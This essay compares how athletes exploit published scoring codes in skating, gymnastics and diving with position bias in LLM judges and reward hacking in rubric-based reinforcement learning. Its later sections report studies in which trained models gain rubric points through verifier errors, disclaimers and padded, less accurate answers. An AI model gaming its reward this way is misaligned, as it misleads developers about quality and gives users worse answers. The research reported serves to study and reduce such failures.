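Here b is positive when A has the favoured position and negative when B has it. Suppose A deserves a lead of 0.5, so that an unbiased judge would prefer it 62% of the time, and appearing second adds a bonus of 1. The judge prefers A 38% of the time when A appears first and 82% when it appears second. The average is 60%, close to the unbiased 62%, so asking in both orders and averaging the results removes nearly all of the distortion.

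But developers often keep the verdicts and discard the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard rule for this, under which a verdict is accepted if it stays the same when the order is swapped and recorded as a tie if it doesn't. In the example, a judge that always picks the side with the higher total will choose B in one order and A in the other, so the rule records a tie and hides A's real lead. For Haiku 4.5, the rule would have turned about 900 comparisons into ties. This is fairer than letting position decide, but it leaves the developer with no information about those pairs.

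Swapping the order also can't correct a bias towards something in the response itself. A judge that favours long answers will pick the longer one in both orders, and that consistency makes the verdict look trustworthy. *DIAL* (2026) therefore treats order effects and agreement with people as separate problems, and uses a limited number of human comparisons to address agreement.

Scoring one response at a time avoids the comparison, but the judge still reads the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges using a five-point rubric favour scores at particular positions in the list, and that the favoured position differs between models. Rotating the list so every score appears equally often in every position removes this bias. Compared with asking ten times in the standard order, rotation detectably improved agreement with human scores in 8 of 12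 cases, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. The other four results were inconclusive.

### Random draws, swaps and separate scores

A random draw gives everyone an equal chance of a good place in the order, as Bruine de Bruin notes, but it does not stop judges from favouring certain places. Luck may even out over a gymnast's career, but she may reach only one Olympic final. Kramer suggests a new draw for every round of diving, so that no pair follows the favourites all evening, although some pairs would then have less time to prepare between dives. Another proposal, in Slate, is to draw the first round at random and reverse the order for the second.

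Random order works better in AI evaluation than in sport because a developer can run thousands of comparisons, so the advantage of a good position averages out. Swapping the order of two responses controls for position even better, because the judge sees the same text in both positions. Sports can't use this method, since a gymnast can't perform the same routine both first and eighth in the same final.

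Sports can also try changing when judges give their marks. Unkelbach and Memmert cite preliminary evidence that judges who wait until the end of the series to give any marks no longer avoid extreme marks for early performers. But this relies on memory, and an Olympic crowd expects a score straight away. Waiting may not help much either. The Eurovision Song Contest switched in 1975 from voting at the end to scoring after each song, and according to Slate, later performers had an advantage under both systems.

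Showing judges the range of performances in advance looks more practical. Fasold and colleagues had handball coaches grade twenty filmed performances from a talent test, after showing half of the coaches the two best and two worst from an earlier test. Coaches who saw no preview gave the highest or lowest grade 7 times in the first ten performances and 17 times in the second ten. Coaches who saw the preview gave those grades 26 times and 23 times. A gymnastics federation could show its judges a few recorded routines before each session at almost no cost.

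Unkelbach and Memmert would also like judges to treat each performance on its own, which is hard for a person who has just watched six others. An LLM judge can do this by starting a new session for each response, but its scores may bunch together. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which separate scores for academic papers fell mostly at 6 and 7, and comparing papers in pairs better identified those that other researchers later cited. In its own test against human scores, however, the advantage of comparisons disappeared after an adjustment for where each method places its scores. Separate scores may therefore rank papers about as well if the developer sets a sensible threshold for a good score.

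Comparisons can also introduce a different order effect. Developers often convert the results into ratings using Elo, a chess rating system that updates each player's rating after every game, so the final ratings depend partly on the order in which the software processes the comparisons.

Performers rarely choose when they compete, except when a coach arranges a team's line-up. Gymnastics finalists draw lots, and the developer's software decides where a model's response appears, so training offers little opportunity to exploit the order. The order can still mislead the developer. If a new model's answers always appear second and the judge favours the second answer, the new model will seem to beat the old one even when it is no better.

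## How do athletes and coaches exploit a published scoring code?

Gymnasts and skaters choose which elements they perform, so a coach can search the scoring code for elements that earn a lot of points for their difficulty. In skating, the ISU leaves the point values to an expert group that includes experienced skaters and coaches. If the group values one jump too highly compared with another, any coach can see it in the code, and their skaters can gain points without breaking a rule or misleading a judge.

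### The value of a failed quad

The ISU's *Communication No. 2089* (2017), the table of values for the 2017–18 season, gave the quadruple Lutz a base value of 13.6. Grades of execution ran from −3 to +3 at the time. A fall brought a grade of −3, which took off 4.0 points, and a separate deduction took off another 1.0. A skater who completed all four rotations and then fell therefore kept 8.6 points. The triple Lutz had a base value of 6.0 and could earn at most 2.1 more for execution, so even a perfect one scored only 8.1.

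A coach choosing between a hard element and an easy one would normally compare expected scores, meaning the average over many attempts:

expected score = p × (score if landed) + (1 − p) × (score if not landed)

Here p is the chance of landing the element. In 2017–18, p did not affect this choice, because a fall on the quad scored more than a landed triple. Rotation did matter, because if the technical panel ruled the quad short of rotation, its base value dropped to 9.5 and a fall left only 4.5. So a skater had good reason to put a quad Lutz in his programme as soon as he could complete the rotations, whether or not he could land it.

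At the 2018 Olympics, Nathan Chen performed six quads in his free skate. Hersh reports in *Balancing act* that they supplied 72.41 of his 115.11 points of base value. Chen was an exceptional jumper, and the ISU had set high values for quads to reward that skill. The rest of the programme suffered. Vincent Zhou, an American who could do four types of quad, told Hersh that six or more "pretty much completely destroys the program", though he then wondered if "destroy" was too strong. A quad Lutz needs speed and a long approach, which leaves less time for anything else.

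The ISU changed several rules at once in 2018. It cut the base values of quads by 8% to 15%, widened the range of grades to −5 to +5, and let skaters repeat only one type of quad instead of two. It also shortened the men's free skate by 30 seconds and reduced its jumping passes (single jumps or combinations) from eight to seven. The table compares the old base values with the new ones, which are from U.S. Figure Skating's *Scoring Guide*.

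| Element | 2017–18 | After the 2018 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Quad Lutz, landed, neutral grade | 13.60 | 11.50 |
| Quad Lutz, fully rotated, with a fall | 8.60 | 4.75 |
| Triple Lutz, neutral grade | 6.00 | 5.90 |
| Triple Lutz, highest grade | 8.10 | 8.85 |

The reform cut the score for a landed quad Lutz by 2.10 points and for one with a fall by 3.85, so a coach now has to consider how likely the skater is to land the jump. In 2025 the Italian skater Nikolaj Memola received 13.64 from the ISU's judges for a good quad Lutz. His compatriot Daniel Grassl, who made a serious error on his but got no deduction for a fall, received about 5.9, according to the ISU's protocol. A quad Lutz with a fall and the lowest grade earns 4.75. ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), a protocol from a junior women's event in September 2026, shows a clean triple Lutz that would have earned 7.25 without a bonus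 for its place in the programme.

Suppose a skater always lands the triple, which scores 7.25 points, while the quad scores 13.64 if he lands it and 4.75 if he falls. The quad has the higher expected score if he lands it more than 28% of the time. A skater who falls on seven attempts out of ten would still gain by trying it, though by less than 0.2 points on average.

The table of values omits some of the points a skater can lose on a failed quad. If his failed quads are also under-rotated, each is worth 3.60 and he needs to land 36% to break even. If the judges also respond to a fall by taking a quarter-point off each of his three component marks, he loses another 2.50 points in the men's free skate and needs to land about half. A skater with an outstanding triple has more to lose by replacing it.

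Coaches also need to know how judges apply a rule. Alexander Lakernik, then the ISU's vice-president for figure skating, told Hersh that judges should start from the +1 or +2 that a good quad would have earned and subtract five for the fall, which gives −4 or −3 instead of −5. With a −4, a fallen quad is worth 5.90 points, and the skater needs to land only 17% of his quads. But Ted Barton, who helped create the scoring system, said judges had lately tended to give falls the lowest available grade. In the September 2026 protocol, all nine judges gave a −5 to a triple flip with a fall, although that jump was also short of rotation.

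Medals depend on rank, so maximising expected score is not always the best strategy either. A skater who leads by six points before his last jump may prefer a safe triple even if the quad has a higher average score, while one who trails by six may need the quad even if its average is lower.

### Jumps saved for the second half

Jumping is harder on tired legs, and skaters used to do most of their jumps early. The ISU's code therefore multiplied the base value of every jump in the second half of a programme by 1.1. A Canadian proposal from 2018, copied in the Golden Skate forum thread *2018-2019 Season*, describes the aim as credit for "even distribution of difficulties in the program".

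But the bonus had no limit, so a skater could always gain by moving one more jump past the halfway point. Suppose a woman has seven jumping passes with a base value of 6 points each. The bonus is worth 2.4 points if she does four of them in the second half and 4.2 if she does all seven there, a gain of 1.8 points for the same jumps.

At the 2018 Olympics the Russian skater Alina Zagitova, who won the women's title, did all seven of her free-skate passes in the second half, when the bonus applied. Hersh's count shows that other leading skaters also favoured the bonus period. Three of the top ten women at the Games, including Zagitova, did all three of their short-programme passes in it. At that season's Russian championships, three of the top ten women did all seven free-skate passes in the bonus period, and five more did five of the seven. Nine of the top ten men at the Olympics did five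 of their eight passes in the bonus period.

Most of these programmes were only slightly unbalanced. In the extreme ones, a rule intended to spread the jumps out had produced a first half with no jumps. Zagitova's skating was difficult because she had to land every jump when she was tired. It was reasonable for the bonus to reward that difficulty, but it did not reward an even distribution of jumps.

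Canada proposed capping the bonus for second-half jumps at two jumping passes in the short programme and four in the free skate. The ISU chose a stricter limit, giving the bonus only to the last pass of the short programme and the last three of the free skate, provided they came in the second half. IFS Magazine's *New Season New Rules* called this the "Zagitova Rule". In *Olympic champ Zagitova reveals technical and artistic battle*, Zagitova said she had put her jumps late because it "gave you more points".

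The limit also created expense for skaters who had done nothing unusual. Tom Zakrajsek, who coached Zhou, supported it but told Hersh that many choreographers had expected the milder version and had already built the next season's programmes around that. Families had to pay for travel to have the programmes changed.

A later change happened to complete the repair. The ISU (2026) announced a maximum of six jump elements, or passes, in singles programmes for 2026–27. Because the bonus applies to the last three, a skater can now collect all of it with three passes in each half. Coaches can still choose which passes get the bonus. In the September 2026 protocol, Sofiia Dzepka opened her last three passes with a Lutz combination, her most valuable element, which had a base value of 14.85, including a bonus of 1.35. Her quad toe loop, which she did first, would have earned a bonus of only 0.95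 in the same place.

### An arm above the head

In 2017–18 the ISU gave judges a list of eight positive features for jumps and recommended +1 for a jump with two of them, +2 for four and +3 for six or more. One feature was "varied position in the air / delay in rotation". A skater could meet it by jumping with an arm above her head.

Because grades rose in steps, a single feature was worth more to some skaters than others. A triple Lutz with three of the eight features would get a +1, worth 0.7 points. Raising an arm added a fourth feature, which could lift the grade to +2, worth 1.4. Judges had discretion over the count, so the extra 0.7 was never guaranteed, but the skater could try for it on every jump. Zagitova recalls being one of the juniors who "did all their jumps with a hand above their heads".

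A position is no longer varied if a skater takes it in every jump. The 2017 rules already limited repetition in other elements. A difficult spin variation counted only the first time a skater attempted it, and no type of difficult turn could count more than twice in a step sequence. The list for jumps had no such limit, and a rubric for a language model could have the same gap.

The ISU's 2018 list, which appears in Golden Skate's *Release by ISU on 9/19/18* (2018), has six features and replaces variation in the air with "very good body position from take-off to landing". To get a +4 or +5, a skater now needs the three features that the ISU considers most important, so she can no longer reach those grades by collecting minor ones.

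This case is less well documented than the second-half bonus. Zagitova's recollection shows that some skaters raised an arm on every jump, but not how many. The ISU may also have dropped the feature for other reasons, since it was rewriting the whole list to fit the wider range of grades.

### The Produnova vault

In gymnastics, execution scores cannot exceed 10, but difficulty scores have had no upper limit since 2006. A gymnast who scores 9.0 for execution can gain at most one more point from cleaner work, but there is no set limit on what she can gain from harder elements. Gymnastics Coaching's *FIG rules cause injury* (2011) complained that judges at that year's World Championships were rewarding difficulty far more than quality. It quoted Bruno Grandi, president of the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG), as saying the code had "mutated into a time bomb".

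Many coaches considered the Produnova, a handspring onto the vaulting table followed by two forward somersaults. A vault is a single element, so the code gives it one difficulty value. The Produnova's was 7.0, compared with 5.8 for the double-twisting Yurchenko, a backward vault with two twists. According to Balance Beam Situation's *Handspring Double Front (Produnova)*, some lower-level gymnasts tried the Produnova before mastering it, fell, and still scored well enough to reach vault finals. A gymnast who doesn't complete the second somersault can land on her head or neck.

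The FIG cut the Produnova's value to 6.4 for the 2017–2020 code. Gymnastics Coaching's *proposed changes in Vault values* (2016) lists cuts of 0.3 to 0.5 for other common vaults. FloGymnastics' *New Quad, New Rules* explains that the FIG lowered vault values generally to match a reduction in the points available for composition on bars, beam and floor. The Produnova lost only 0.2 more than the double-twisting Yurchenko.

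Even so, a cut of that size can matter. Judges deduct 1.0 for a fall, so a Produnova with a fall kept 6.0 points of its difficulty value before the change and 5.4 afterwards. The table shows how far each figure exceeded the value of a safer vault, assuming the vaults had the same faults apart from the fall.

| Safer vault, landed | Advantage of a fallen Produnova before 2017 | Advantage from 2017 |
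|---|---|---|
| Yurchenko with two twists | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Yurchenko with one and a half twists | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Yurchenko with one twist | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A gymnast who could do a vault with two twists no longer gained by falling on a Produnova. One who could do only a single twist still did, and she was probably the weaker gymnast. Real Produnovas with falls usually have other faults too, such as a very low landing, so these figures overstate the advantage. But a modest cut still deters strong gymnasts more than weak ones, because a weak gymnast's safer vault is worth so little.

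In *Produnova downgraded from 7.0 to 6.4*, Rick Mc (2016), a career gymnastics coach, doubted that lowering the vault's difficulty score would be enough. He wanted the FIG to ban the vault for women for the time being, along with the men's handspring triple front. Alternatively, he suggested marking dangerous performances so severely that nobody could reach a final with one.

### Low values as a safety measure

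The cut to the Produnova's value is one example of a committee giving a dangerous element a lower value than its difficulty deserves, so that fewer athletes attempt it. In 2019, the FIG defended its low value for Simone Biles's new beam dismount partly on these grounds, citing the risk of a bad landing.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a low value is deliberate or careless. In 2021 Biles introduced a Yurchenko with two piked somersaults, and many fans thought its value of 6.6 was too low. Balance Beam Situation's *Simone's Vault Value* (2021) compares it with the men's code. Biles's vault was worth 0.2 more than the Produnova in the women's code but 0.4 more in the men's, which suggests that the women's committee had undervalued it. But the gap between Biles's vault and one introduced by the South Korean gymnast Yeo Seojeong, a forward somersault with two twists, was 0.4 in both codes,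 which suggests that the value was fine. Balance Beam Situation concludes that the values follow no consistent logic, though it considers the value of the 2019 dismount clearly wrong.

Giving an element a low value is also an imprecise way to prevent injuries, because it takes as many points from a gymnast who lands the element safely every time as from one who is likely to get hurt. A larger deduction for falls takes far fewer points from the safe gymnast, because she rarely falls. The ISU used both methods in 2018, which is why the score for a failed quad dropped more than the score for a landed one. Only a ban stops a gymnast who is desperate enough or whose other options are poor enough.

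Bans are simple, and federations can lift them later. The ISU long prohibited somersault jumps in figure skating, but it removed them from its list of illegal elements (ISU, 2024), and skaters have been able to do them without a penalty since the 2024–25 season.

Rule-makers can also keep the same element values but count fewer elements. For 2025–2028, the FIG cut the number that count in men's routines from ten to eight on every apparatus except vault. EssentiallySports reports that the FIG's technical committee gave health and safety as the reason. Critics objected that the routines would become less exciting. Gymnasts no longer have an incentive to add a ninth and tenth difficult element when they are already tired, but they still have one to make the other eight as hard as possible.

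### Do harder attempts get extra credit for execution?

A gymnast might gain more from a hard element than its listed value. Execution judges are supposed to ignore difficulty, but if it impresses them, they may mark a hard routine more generously than an easy one with the same faults. Researchers call this error difficulty bias.

In *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* (2014), Morgan and Rotthoff analysed the 2009 World Championships and found that gymnasts with harder routines received higher execution scores. This could be because better gymnasts do harder routines and also do them better. Rotthoff tried to account for this in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* by comparing each gymnast's routines on different apparatus at the 2013 championships. He again found an effect for women, but none for men.

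He gives the example of Larisa Iordache, who came fourth in the women's all-around. A bars routine one standard deviation harder would have added 0.89 points to her difficulty score, which alone would have left her fourth. With the extra execution credit that he attributes to difficulty bias, she would have come third.

Rotthoff's estimates imply that most women had little to gain in this way. In his basic model for women, a routine of average difficulty scores about 0.34 standard deviations higher for execution than one that is a standard deviation easier. Raising difficulty another standard deviation adds only about 0.05, and beyond that the predicted execution score falls. The main finding is that easy routines got low execution marks. He found a much larger effect, however, for women from the countries with the strongest records on an apparatus.

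Some of this could arise with unbiased judges. A gymnast who is better on beam than on bars will probably have both a harder routine and cleaner execution on beam. A failed performance can also lower both scores, because the difficulty panel credits only what the gymnast actually did. The lowest execution score in Rotthoff's data is 9.14 standard deviations below the mean, which is where a zero on women's vault would fall, given that event's mean of 8.59 and standard deviation of 0.94. A vault with no execution score probably had no difficulty score either. One outlier that extreme can strongly affect a fitted curve, and could account for part of the difference between women and men.

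Diving seems to show the opposite pattern. The sport's international federation warns its judges about difficulty bias, and McGee, Downey and Berg looked for it in 39,105 dives by 1,911 American high-school students (*Measuring Sources of Bias in Diving Competitions*, 2023). At this level, usually five judges mark each dive from 0 to 10. Officials add the middle three marks and multiply the sum by the dive's degree of difficulty, which ranged from 1.0 to 3.4 in these data. McGee and colleagues compared the sum for each dive, before the multiplication, with the diver's own average.

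For each extra point of difficulty in a dive, the summed score fell by 3.26 for girls and 2.20 for boys, after adjustment for age and how late in the meet the dive came. McGee and colleagues interpret this as harsher judging of harder dives, and suggest that a diver is better off doing an easy dive well than a hard one badly.

The simpler explanation is that people do hard dives less well, so even perfectly fair judges would give them lower marks. Using a diver's average to measure her ability wrongly assumes that she should get the same marks for a simple forward dive as for two and a half somersaults. The advice about easy dives also doesn't follow from the figures. A girl who gets three 5s for a dive with a difficulty of 2.0 scores 15 × 2.0 = 30 points. By the estimate, her sum would fall to about 13.4 on a dive with a difficulty of 2.5, but she would score 13.4 × 2.5 = 33.5 points, 3.5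 more than for the easier dive.

The gymnastics and diving results are compatible because both mix the judges' behaviour with the quality of the performance. In gymnastics, talent for a particular apparatus raises both difficulty and execution, while in diving, harder dives are more demanding, which lowers the marks. An experiment could isolate the judges' behaviour by showing them the same filmed routine and telling half of them that its difficulty score was higher. In diving, researchers could also compare marks with measurements from video. McGee and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained judges' marks closely matched the height of the splash, the angle of entry and the distance from the board. If the match is equally good for easy and hard dives, difficulty is unlikely to bias the marks much in either direction.

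Coaches may act as though the bias exists, whether or not it does. Rotthoff mentions a claim that at least one country chooses very difficult routines and accepts lower execution scores. That strategy can make sense even with unbiased judges, because only the execution score has an upper limit.

### The case for open-ended codes

Some coaches and officials think the purpose of the sport is to pursue difficulty. Barton compares quads to 100-metre times and high-jump heights, as measures of what athletes can physically do. Alex Ouriashev, a coach who opposed the 2018 cuts, compared quads to the diamonds in a ring, which everyone looks at instead of the metal.

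Skating has become more difficult. Within two seasons of her Olympic win, Zagitova was struggling to keep up with younger women who could do quads, and she praised them for it. Dzepka, who placed first in the free skate in September 2026, opened it with a quad toe loop that scored 12.21. The ISU had already lowered the value of quads before any of this happened. The *Scoring Guide* even lists jumps with five rotations, at 14.00 points each. Better training and equipment may also have contributed, but skaters would have had little reason to spend years learning quads if the points had stopped at three rotations.

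Learning quads is different from raising an arm above the head on every jump. The ISU put a high value on quads because it wanted skaters to learn them, and they did, but other things it valued, such as choreography, suffered. A federation can try to fix that by adjusting the balance between them, without having to treat the skaters' response as a misuse of the rule.

Progress also requires failed attempts, and how much those are worth depends on the code. Fabio Bianchetti, who chaired the ISU's technical committee for singles and pairs, told Hersh that some people wanted a jump with a fall to get no value. He disagreed because he thought the code should account for the risk in a difficult jump. In the earlier example, the skater needs to land 28% of his quad Lutzes to make the attempt worthwhile. If a fall earned nothing and still brought the one-point deduction, he would need to land 56%,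 and would have to wait longer before trying the jump in competition.

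## Do AI systems trained on rubrics exploit them in the same way?

Rubric-based RL gives a language model points for items on a list, much as a scoring code gives a skater points for jumps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) examines whether a model that learns to collect these points also gives better answers to medical and scientific questions. The paper distinguishes two kinds of failure. In verifier failure, the LLM judge awards points for a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In rubric-design failure, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits or undervalues something important. Skating has both problems, since a technical panel can miss an under-rotated jump and the ISU's table of values can overrate a quad with a fall.

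### Two verifiers and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues started from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave each question its own rubric. The verifier answered yes or no for every criterion, and the policy received this reward:

reward = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features avoided) / total weight

Suppose the chest-pain rubric, whose criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2, also listed telling the user to wait until morning as a fault with a weight of −2. A response that meets the criteria worth 5 and 2 and avoids the fault earns (5 + 2 + 2) / 12 = 0.75.

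The researchers ran the same training with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses but had no influence on training. On the original model's responses, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were giving credit that the majority did not.

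### Credit for criteria the response didn't meet

As training goes on, the verifier credits criteria that it didn't credit before. Some of these new credits reflect better answers and some are mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses at checkpoints 25 training steps apart and calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

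Suppose that between two checkpoints the verifier starts crediting four more criteria, worth 5, 3, 1 and 1. The three reference judges all reject the criterion worth 3 and one of those worth 1. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1) / 10 = 40%. If one judge had accepted the criterion worth 3, the rate would have been 10%.

| Training verifier | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
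|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak verifier is better evidence of exploitation than the level of any of these rates. An imperfect verifier may give a different verdict when a response changes slightly, so some new credits would be wrong even if the policy had learnt nothing. That could account for much of the steady rate under the strong verifier. The panel may also be wrong when it disagrees with the strong verifier. In a separate test of agreement with medical experts' verdicts, the strong verifier scored 80.2 out of 100, the panel's members between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak verifier 76.3.

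In medicine, the panel's score for the model trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving, while the verifier's own score kept climbing, so wrong credits must have been accumulating. A rising share of mistakes among new credits does not show this by itself, because the share can also rise when a policy runs out of genuine improvements.

HealthBench, an outside test that uses medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

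Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They did repeat the medical experiment with the weak verifier on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

They then used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

- In 36% of cases the verifier accepted part of a criterion as the whole, for instance when a response named two symptoms and the criterion required three.
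- In 35% it credited something that the response had left unsaid or only implied, such as the reason for recommending a test.
- In 29% it accepted a statement on the right topic that wasn't the one the criterion asked for.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The closest counterpart in sport is a technical panel that gives full value to a jump short of rotation. The panel can also give partial credit, but a yes-or-no verifier has to give a half-met criterion full credit or none. The points that skaters kept for a fallen quad are a looser match, because the ISU had written that partial credit into its code and the officials who awarded it were applying the rules correctly.

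When skaters exploited the second-half bonus, their programmes all changed in the same direction, but the proportions here barely changed during training. No single loophole seems to have become dominant, although the categories are broad enough that they could hide one.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

To look for rubric-design failure, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the original model with the medical model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three judge models gave both sets of verdicts, so differences in judging ability can't explain the reversal.

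The judges who worked without rubrics also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only in completeness. Its overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell less when it was trained with a stronger verifier. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one.

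These judges had no rubric for the individual question, but their prompt included general instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they made the judges more likely to rule against long answers.

The correctness scale also depended on the number of errors. A response with one or two wrong claims was supposed to get about a 5, and one with three or four about a 3. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are wrong. An answer with 20 claims would contain one error and get about a 5, while an answer with 60 claims would contain three and get about a 3, even though the accuracy per claim is the same. The trained model's responses were nearly three times as long as the original's, at 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. The lower correctness rating may therefore be largely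 an effect of length, though a patient who reads the longer answer still encounters more false claims.

### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding responses for what they included. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria, which require a response to contain something, such as three named symptoms, a particular fact or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require a response to be free of errors or of some unwanted content, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

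Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can attach one to almost any medical answer, just as junior skaters could raise an arm on every jump. But disclaimers had little weight, and by the published figures they account for only about a fifth of the gain in rubric score. Nearly half of the gain came from specific factual statements, which are harder to produce and often useful.

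Programmes packed with quads are a better comparison for those facts, because the jumps were real achievements. But a skater can add only so much, because a programme has a fixed length and a maximum number of jumping passes. In gymnastics, a ninth element on bars earns nothing, and judges deduct points for any fault in it. The Code of Points has deductions for common faults in any routine, whereas a rubric penalises only the faults its author thought of for that question, so the policy lost few points by adding text.

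The evidence for this explanation is correlational. When the policy's answer to a given question met more presence-based criteria, it also tended to be longer (r = 0.53) and to contain more wrong claims (r = 0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to the number of these criteria met (r = −0.01). HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76% of the weight on presence and 22% on absence, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 there, compared with 1.02 on the other set of questions. The smaller drop fits the explanation, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

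### Testing the explanation

An experiment on this question needs a trustworthy measure of quality. Wang and colleagues avoid needing one by planting a known bias in the judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task whose true score a program can calculate. The models had to explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and the program computed exactly which ones determined the decision.

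With a reward that penalised both missing and irrelevant reasons, the true score rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Another reward gave credit for the right reasons but did not penalise irrelevant ones, like a rubric with only presence-based criteria. The model trained on it cited an average of 7.4 features instead of 6.1. It earned 0.974 from the flawed reward, but its true score fell to 0.692. Its explanations became slightly shorter, so a model can pad an answer with irrelevant reasons without making it longer.

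This is good causal evidence that rewarding only inclusion leads to padding, at least on a narrow task. The size of the harm is less certain. A closely related reward lowered the final true score by 0.218 in the original set-up, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten repetitions with other software and models. In another run, an LLM judge identified the cited reasons, and the reward still penalised irrelevant ones. The model finished at 0.865, level with the models trained on the exact score. This was a single run, but it shows that using an LLM judge doesn't always lead to reward hacking.

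*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. In its medical experiments, which were run three times, training on a summed rubric raised coverage of relevant content from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness, measured on physicians' criteria not used in training, from 54.1 to 26.0. Further runs used the same rubric criteria, word for word, but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the response met all of them. Appropriateness then ended at 34.9, so the drop was about a third smaller.

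Other changes to the reward did little. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and deducting points for needless medical tests left it at 25.3. This suggests that better weights alone would not solve the problem. However, only 2.6% of the criteria became deductions, so it was a weak test of adding more penalties.

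When a rubric adds up points across criteria, a policy can make up for failing the most important criterion by meeting several less important ones. Skating's 2017–18 scoring table allowed the same thing, since the points for a quadruple jump more than made up for a fall. But in the medical experiment, grouping the criteria recovered only part of the loss, so adding points can't be the whole explanation either.

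Training on a rubric can even make a policy worse at something the rubric rewards. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tracked scores for separate groups of criteria during training on general chat. The total score kept rising while the scores for conciseness steadily fell. The rubrics asked for concise answers, but other criteria carried much more weight. Choreography suffered in the same way when skaters added quads, although the code gives marks for composition.

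### Cases where rubric training helped

The reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found does not always happen. Xia and colleagues' model got worse late in training but stayed ahead of the original on outside tests. On Arena-Hard, in which an LLM judge compares whole answers, its score rose from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8 and averaged 67.4 in the last third of training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with checkable answers, its score rose from 36.4% to an average of 40.7%. A judge's preferences cannot explain the GPQA gain, but chance might. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared two training methods on the same questions, and the difference between them ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points over three runs.

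The verdict can also depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two language models compare responses from the original model and the rubric-trained one, without showing them a rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the original model won.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | GPT-5.6-luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
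| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges preferred the original model in medicine and almost always preferred the trained one in writing, but they disagreed almost completely in science. If a finding rests on one rubric-free judge, choosing another could therefore reverse it. Mahmoud and colleagues' three judges all favoured the original medical model, but they were following the same instructions.

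In an earlier study, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and recruited 25 machine-learning specialists to compare its plans with the original model's. The specialists preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, finding them sounder and better at meeting the stated requirements. However, they more often judged the original model's plans more feasible (64%) and clearer to carry out (56%). Extra complexity therefore had drawbacks here too, but the benefits outweighed them.

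Goel and colleagues had taken three precautions. They noticed in early experiments that the plans were getting much longer, so they penalised any plan over 750 words, much as skating limits the length of a programme. Their grader also gave no credit for a criterion if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. Finally, they used the model from step 100 of training, so the 70% figure doesn't reflect what happened after about step 120, when the grader's scores kept rising but those of a stronger reference judge began to diverge from them.

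Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on rubrics for following detailed instructions shortened responses by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens (words or parts of words), and raised the number with a perfect rubric score from 21 to 30 out of 81. In *RubricArmor* (2026), rubric training on ordinary chat queries improved three models on outside evaluations, and the gains from the paper's own rubrics remained after adjusting for length and style.

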